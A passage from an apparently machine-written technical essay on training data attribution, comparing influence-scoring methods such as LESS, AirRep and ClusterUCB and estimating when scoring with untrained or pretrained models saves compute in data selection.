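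Part of the trouble was the model's confidence. The usual loss gradient contains the same factor as TRAK's $Q$, so it nearly vanishes on a token that the model has learned well, even if that token contains the fact. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient, which omits this factor, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per function, this raised the recall of plain gradient products from 0.01 to 1.00. If a model has not yet trained on the facts, its loss gradient should not vanish on the answer tokens, because it still assigns them low probability.

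### Text encoders trained on influence

Gecko's results show that a text encoder can find relevant passages without information about which ones affect a model. To measure such effects, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned 10,000 copies of a small language model, each on a subset of 1,000 examples, and recorded each copy's loss on other examples. They then trained GTE-Small, an encoder with 30 million weights, to predict which subsets would help most with a given example. The trained encoder, AirRep, can score new datasets without being trained on them.

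The table gives LDS on four datasets that Sun and colleagues kept out of AirRep's training.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small, before this training | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| LoGra (best gradient method) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Ordinary text similarity was almost useless on three of the four datasets but matched the best gradient method on SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. AirRep matched or beat the gradient method on all four. A scorer can evidently learn about influence without seeing the target dataset, but AirRep needed thousands of training runs on other data.

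Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on data selection, identifying the source of data and sorting examples by task, but not on fact tracing. Its training may suit those tasks better than fact tracing. Losses after training on 1,000 random examples show which kinds of text help, but reveal little about which single document the model learned a name or a date from.

### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have traced facts with a checkpoint that had definitely not trained on them. Yu and colleagues' invented facts would make such an experiment fairly easy. One could score every document with Qwen3.5-4B before fine-tuning and compare its recall with that of the fine-tuned model, BM25 and a text encoder. A network with random weights would show how much of the result comes from matching tokens.

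The original model might even beat the fine-tuned one when both use the usual gradients, since its gradients for the invented answers have not yet shrunk. The test would be harder with irrelevant documents in the query's format, because a model that wasn't trained on the facts may respond mainly to the format. FTRACE-Synth would be harder still, since an entity may appear as 3300 in the query and MMMCCC in the document.

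Recall would show only whether the original model can find documents that state a fact. To test whether it can find the documents the fine-tuned model learned the fact from, researchers would have to remove each method's top documents, fine-tune again and count how many questions the model no longer answers correctly. If 50 documents contributed to learning the same fact, they would need to remove many at once, because otherwise the model would still learn it from the rest.

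## When does skipping training pay under a small compute budget?

Scores from an untrained model can be the better choice even when they are worse than a trained model's, if skipping training saves enough compute and there is a good use for the saved compute. Attribution methods use compute to train the scoring models and to compute gradients. Skipping training saves only the training compute, so the saving depends on how much of the total goes to training.

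### What one scoring model costs

Let one unit be the compute for one epoch of training on the whole target dataset. During an epoch the model runs forwards and backwards through every example once. Computing gradient features takes the same two passes per example, so scoring the whole dataset also costs about one unit. Zhang and colleagues trained each TRAK model on a random half of the data, so $E$ epochs of training cost $E/2$ units:

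$$\text{trained model}=\frac{E}{2}+1,\qquad \text{untrained model}=1.$$

| Target model | Epochs | Units per trained model | Saved by skipping training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network on MNIST | 50 | 26 | 96% |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 | 20 | 11 | 91% |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 3 | 2.5 | 60% |

*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* reports that, for Qwen3-4B-Base, computing gradient features took 0.39 seconds per example and LoRA training took 0.29 seconds, so a gradient pass took about 1.4 times as long as training. The running times for LESS, discussed below, imply a ratio of about 0.4. Over that range, skipping training saves between 88% and 96% of the compute at 20 epochs and between 52% and 79% at three.

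Skipping training saves only a small fraction of the compute when a model scores far more data than it trains on. In the pretraining experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, skipping the proxies' training would have saved at most 2.6% of the compute for selection.

The formula also counts the compute for training that may have happened anyway. Someone who wants to explain an existing model already has one set of trained weights, and scoring with those takes one unit of compute, the same as scoring with random weights. Skipping training then saves only the compute needed to train the other models in the ensemble. The full saving is available only before the target model exists, which is the usual situation in data selection.

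For a deployed model, most of the attribution compute may go to explaining a large number of answers. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) moves most of the work to a preparation stage. The method starts from the trained weights and simulates two short training runs, one with slightly more weight on an example and one with slightly less. Comparing the two resulting models' outputs gives that example's influence on any answer without computing a new gradient. But the accuracy of the scores levelled off only after about 200 simulated steps per run, so preparing 5,000 examples would take two million steps. The derivation also assumes that the average training gradient is close to zero, so the method still needs a trained model.

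### Ten trained networks or 110 random ones

Zhang and colleagues used ten trained ResNet-9 models on CIFAR-2. At 11 units of compute each, the ensemble took 110 units, enough to compute scores from 110 random networks. The fair comparison is therefore between ten trained networks and 110 random ones, but none of the experiments described so far includes it. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues averaged up to 100 random networks, which took about as much compute as four trained ones, but they compared the result with zero rather than with trained networks.

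A simple model shows what the extra networks could add. Suppose each random network's scores are the sum of a component that all random networks share and independent noise. If $\kappa$ is the variance of the noise divided by that of the shared component, the LDS of an average over $M$ networks is roughly

$$\text{LDS}_M=\frac{\text{LDS}_\infty}{\sqrt{1+\kappa/M}}.$$

With $\kappa=10$ and a limit of 0.10, one network reaches an LDS of 0.03, ten reach 0.07 and 110 reach 0.096. Another thousand would add less than 0.005, because extra networks only reduce noise and don't replace what training would have taught them. For 110 networks to match the LDS of 0.32 that ten trained networks reached on CIFAR-2, the limit would have to be about 0.33.

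Random networks make more sense when the budget is below 11 units, which is too small for even one fully trained CIFAR-2 model. But partial training is still possible at that budget. A scoring model trained for one epoch on half the data takes 1.5 units in total, so six units are enough for either six random networks or four partly trained ones. Since gradients change fastest in the first few epochs, the four partly trained networks may well be the better choice.

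Scoring WikiText-2 with pretrained GPT-2 takes one unit of compute, 92% less than the 12.5 units needed with five fine-tuned copies. However, there is only one public checkpoint of that size, so scores can't be averaged over several models. Repeating the calculation with new random projections would reduce the error from projecting the gradients, but it wouldn't change the gradients themselves.

### Counting the final training run

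When attribution is used for data selection, the compute total should include training on the selected data. Zhang and colleagues kept 60% of WikiText-2 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on it for three epochs, which takes 1.8 units of compute. Scoring with the pretrained model adds one unit, and computing gradients for the 481 evaluation passages adds about 0.1. The total is about 2.9 units, compared with 3 for fine-tuning on the whole dataset.

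Scoring with the pretrained model therefore took much less compute than scoring with five fine-tuned ones, but scoring and then training on the selection took almost as much as fine-tuning on all the data. The experiment compares the selected data only with a random 60%, which takes 1.8 units to train on. The compute used to score the data and train on the selection would be enough to fine-tune on about 97% of the data, chosen at random.

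In general, keeping a fraction $f$ of the data and training for $E$ epochs costs $1+fE$ units with an untrained scoring model of the target's size. This is less than training on everything only if

$$(1-f)\,E>1.$$

At $f=0.6$ and $E=3$ the left side is 1.2, so the condition barely holds. With a single epoch, which is common in pretraining, it never holds. Scoring the data then takes as much compute as training on it, and selection can save compute only if the scoring model is smaller than the target model. Selection may still be worth the compute if the selected data produces a better model than the full dataset does.

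### Where the hours go in LESS

Computing gradient features for a pool of 270,000 instructions took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on one A100 graphics card, or 12 hours for each of four checkpoints. Wizwand's *Instruction Tuning Data Selection Efficiency on Instruction Tuning Datasets 270k examples (train)*, a page on a site that collects published results, lists six hours for the warmup. Matching the stored gradients to a target task took less than a minute.

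Dropping the warmup alone would therefore save only 11% of the 54 hours. But the four checkpoints come from the warmup run, so dropping it would also leave only one set of weights, and going from four checkpoints to one saves 36 hours.

Whether those hours are worthwhile depends on what else they could be used for. Four epochs of warmup training on 5% of the pool took six hours, so four epochs on the whole pool should take about 120 hours. The table adds six hours for training on each 5% selection, assuming that this also takes four epochs. The last column estimates the average if all the hours were used to train on random data. It assumes the average rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, from 46.0 at 5% of the pool to 49.6 at 100%.

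| How the data was chosen | Total hours | Average score | Estimate for random data at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 6 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | About 6 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Base model's gradients | 18 | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| One warmup checkpoint | Up to 24 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| LESS, four checkpoints | 60 | 49.3 | 48.8 |
| Whole pool | 120 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Going from four warmup checkpoints to one saves 36 hours and lowers the score by 1.5 points. Skipping the warmup as well saves at most another six hours and lowers the score by a further 1.6 points. When compute is limited, using fewer checkpoints is therefore a much better way to save time than skipping training.

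On these estimates, most of the advantage of LESS over random selection also disappears at equal compute, and selecting data with the base model's gradients does worse than selecting it at random. The estimates are rough because they rely on linear interpolation between two measurements and on a warmup time from a secondary source. Xia and colleagues did not train on intermediate amounts of random data. Still, their 3.3-point advantage over random selection comes from comparing a 60-hour procedure with a six-hour one.

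The case for LESS is much stronger when its stored gradients are reused, since one set serves any number of target tasks as long as the pool and the scoring model stay the same. Spread over ten tasks, the 54 hours become 5.4 per task, for a total of 11.4 hours each. With that much compute, random data would score an estimated 46.8, well below the 49.3 for LESS. A team that fine-tunes many specialised models from one pool therefore has much more reason to spend compute on good scores than someone who fine-tunes once.

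Wizwand also lists GIST, a selection method from February 2026, at 1.5 hours for the warmup and 12 hours for gradients. Both are exactly a quarter of the LESS figures, which is how long one warmup epoch and gradients from one checkpoint would take. The page gives only running times, so it doesn't show how much accuracy GIST loses.

### Reusing old gradients

If most of the compute goes on repeated gradient passes, reducing the compute those passes need may be better than skipping training. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* does this by reusing old gradients for most of the pool. Its experiments selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 5,000 general instructions from Dolly, with 100 GSM8K problems as the target.

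The first test kept the training examples' gradients from step 80 of the warmup and combined them with the target's gradients from step 120. The target set is small, so updating its gradients takes little compute. Across seven combinations of model, pool and target, the resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.952 to 0.991 with fully recomputed ones, but they missed 10% to 22% of the examples that belonged in the top tenth.

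To correct this, the method recomputes only the gradients that could change the selection:

1. Score every example with its old gradient and the target's new gradient.
2. Recompute the gradients of the highest-scoring 30%.
3. Fit a straight line from old to new scores on those examples, and use it to adjust the old scores of the rest.
4. Select from the combined list and store the new gradients for the next round.

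Suppose the true cutoff for the top tenth is a score of 0.8 and the adjusted old scores are never wrong by more than 0.1. An example with an adjusted old score below 0.7 cannot have a true score of 0.8, so it does not need to be recomputed. When the method recomputed 30% of the scores, it recovered the same top 1,000 as a full recomputation in all seven cases.

Over four checkpoints, this takes one pass over the full pool and three over 30% of it, or 1.9 gradients per example instead of 4. If the same ratio held for LESS, it would save about 25 of the 48 hours, roughly four times as much as skipping the warmup. That may be optimistic, because the checkpoints in this test were only 640 examples apart (80 steps of eight examples). In LESS, the model trains on about 13,500 examples between checkpoints, so its old gradients would probably be further out of date.

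The method saves no compute at the first checkpoint, because it has to start from a full set of gradients. With one selection per checkpoint, it reduces the compute used for selection by a factor of 1.54 over two rounds and 2.29 over five.

The early-training results are the most relevant to scores from untrained models. When the stored gradients came from step 40 and the target's from step 80, the rank correlation for Qwen3-4B-Base was 0.91, but the two top-scoring tenths of the pool shared only 63% of their examples. For Llama-3.2-1B, they shared 86%. The experiments did not include stored gradients from step zero, where the mismatch might be larger. A high rank correlation between untrained and trained scores would therefore be weak evidence that both select the same data, because most of the pool is far from the selection cutoff.

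### Scoring fewer examples

ClusterUCB (Wang et al.) saves compute by leaving most examples unscored at the later checkpoints. Its clustering step needs one gradient pass over the whole pool, and scoring 20% of the pool at each of four checkpoints takes another 0.8 passes. The total of 1.8 passes is close to the 1.9 for reusing old gradients, and less than half of the four that LESS needs for similar results.

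With the 20% picked at random and no clustering, the method needed only 0.8 passes. It beat random selection by 2.1 points, compared with 3.8 for full LESS, so a fifth of the gradient compute gave more than half of the benefit. Based on the running times for LESS, the warmup and these partial passes would together take about 16 hours, compared with 12 for one full pass with the base model.

Clustering helps because influential examples are concentrated in a few groups. With GSM8K as the target, the search found 94% of the highest-scoring examples by scoring only a fifth of the pool. For TyDiQA it found 69%, possibly because useful examples for a multilingual task are more spread out.

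### Accurate scores can still choose bad data

Saving compute on gradients doesn't help if the selection rule uses the scores badly. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, choosing the 1,000 examples with the highest fully recomputed scores gave 26.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 38.9% for random selection. All the selected examples were GSM8K problems, most of similar length, and none came from Dolly.

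The size of that gap is uncertain because it comes mostly from one of the three random seeds. The differences were 33.3 points, 4.5 points and almost zero. Retraining on the same data could also change accuracy by up to 8.9 points. The experiment does show that the top-scoring examples were no better than random ones, even though they came from the same dataset as the test.

Quotas corrected the problem without additional gradients. Taking equal numbers of examples from GSM8K and Dolly, and from four length groups within each, raised accuracy to 55.3%. Random selection already gives a nearly even split between the two sources and a wide range of lengths, so the quotas alone don't explain the gain. The influence scores apparently did pick better examples within each group. With old gradients and a 30% refresh, accuracy was 51.0%.

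The right quotas were hard to guess, though. On 200 GSM8K questions, an equal split between the sources gave 65.5%, while taking 70% from GSM8K gave 40.0%. Choosing quotas by trial requires several training runs, which also count toward the compute budget.

This comparison with random data wasn't at equal compute either. Selecting 1,000 examples with full recomputation took 4,049 seconds, and training on them took another 1,433. In that total time, the model could have trained on about 3,800 random examples, even without counting the warmup.

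### Cheap alternatives

Random selection takes no compute and BM25 takes almost none, so any gradient method should first beat these two. Xia and colleagues tested two other low-compute methods on the LESS pool, and both did worse than random selection, which averaged 46.0 on the three benchmarks. DSIR, which matches short word sequences, averaged 42.5, and RDS, which compares the model's last-layer representations, averaged 42.8.

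A single example suggests why similarity can mislead. For a Bengali question about a passage, RDS selected Bengali texts from other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. A text encoder built for search might do better than the language model's last layer, which RDS uses to measure similarity.

Random selection may be even harder to beat when the pool is large. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* cites *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2025), by Tingyu Xia and others, as reporting that many selection methods score below random selection at scale. This may be partly because a large random sample already covers most of what the model needs.

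### Choosing between the options

Random weights are worth considering when no pretrained checkpoint exists, the compute budget is too small to train a scoring model, and a rough measure of similarity is enough. Small image classifiers that train for many epochs fit these conditions best. The scores should first outperform a comparison of pixels and labels, which takes even less compute. If the target model is already trained, using its weights takes no more compute than using random ones.

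A pretrained checkpoint is a reasonable choice when the model can already nearly do the fine-tuning task, as with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning will run for enough epochs that the compute saved exceeds the compute used by the gradient pass. It is also useful when someone needs the scores before training can start, for instance to decide which data to license.

For instruction tuning, a short warmup is usually better than skipping training. With a single checkpoint, LESS would take up to 18 hours to select data, and skipping the warmup would save at most six of them. If 18 hours is too much, scoring only a random fifth of the pool is probably better than skipping the warmup.

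A proxy becomes attractive when the pool is much larger than the selection. If a scoring model of size $s$ makes $c$ gradient passes over $N$ examples, and a target of size $t$ then trains on $k$ of them for $E$ epochs, the cost of scoring relative to final training is roughly

$$\frac{c\,N\,s}{E\,k\,t}.$$

Selecting 5% of a pool by running a model of the target's size over it once takes five times as much compute as training the target on that 5% for four epochs. A smaller proxy model would have to be a fifth of the target's size for selection and training to take equal compute, or a twentieth if selection uses four checkpoints. Xia and colleagues found that Pythia-14M could select useful data for much larger Pythia models, even though it couldn't do the tasks itself. A proxy is less certain to work for a target from another model family. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Mistral-7B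 scored 39.7% on GSM8K when trained on data selected by Qwen3-4B-Base and 42.7% when trained on random data, but these were single runs, so the difference could be chance.

Often the best choice is to skip attribution. If the plan is to keep most of the data, train for one or two epochs, or fine-tune for a single task, the compute for scoring is usually better used for extra training on randomly chosen data. Attribution is also usually unnecessary when a word search answers the question, as it often does for someone looking for documents that state a fact.
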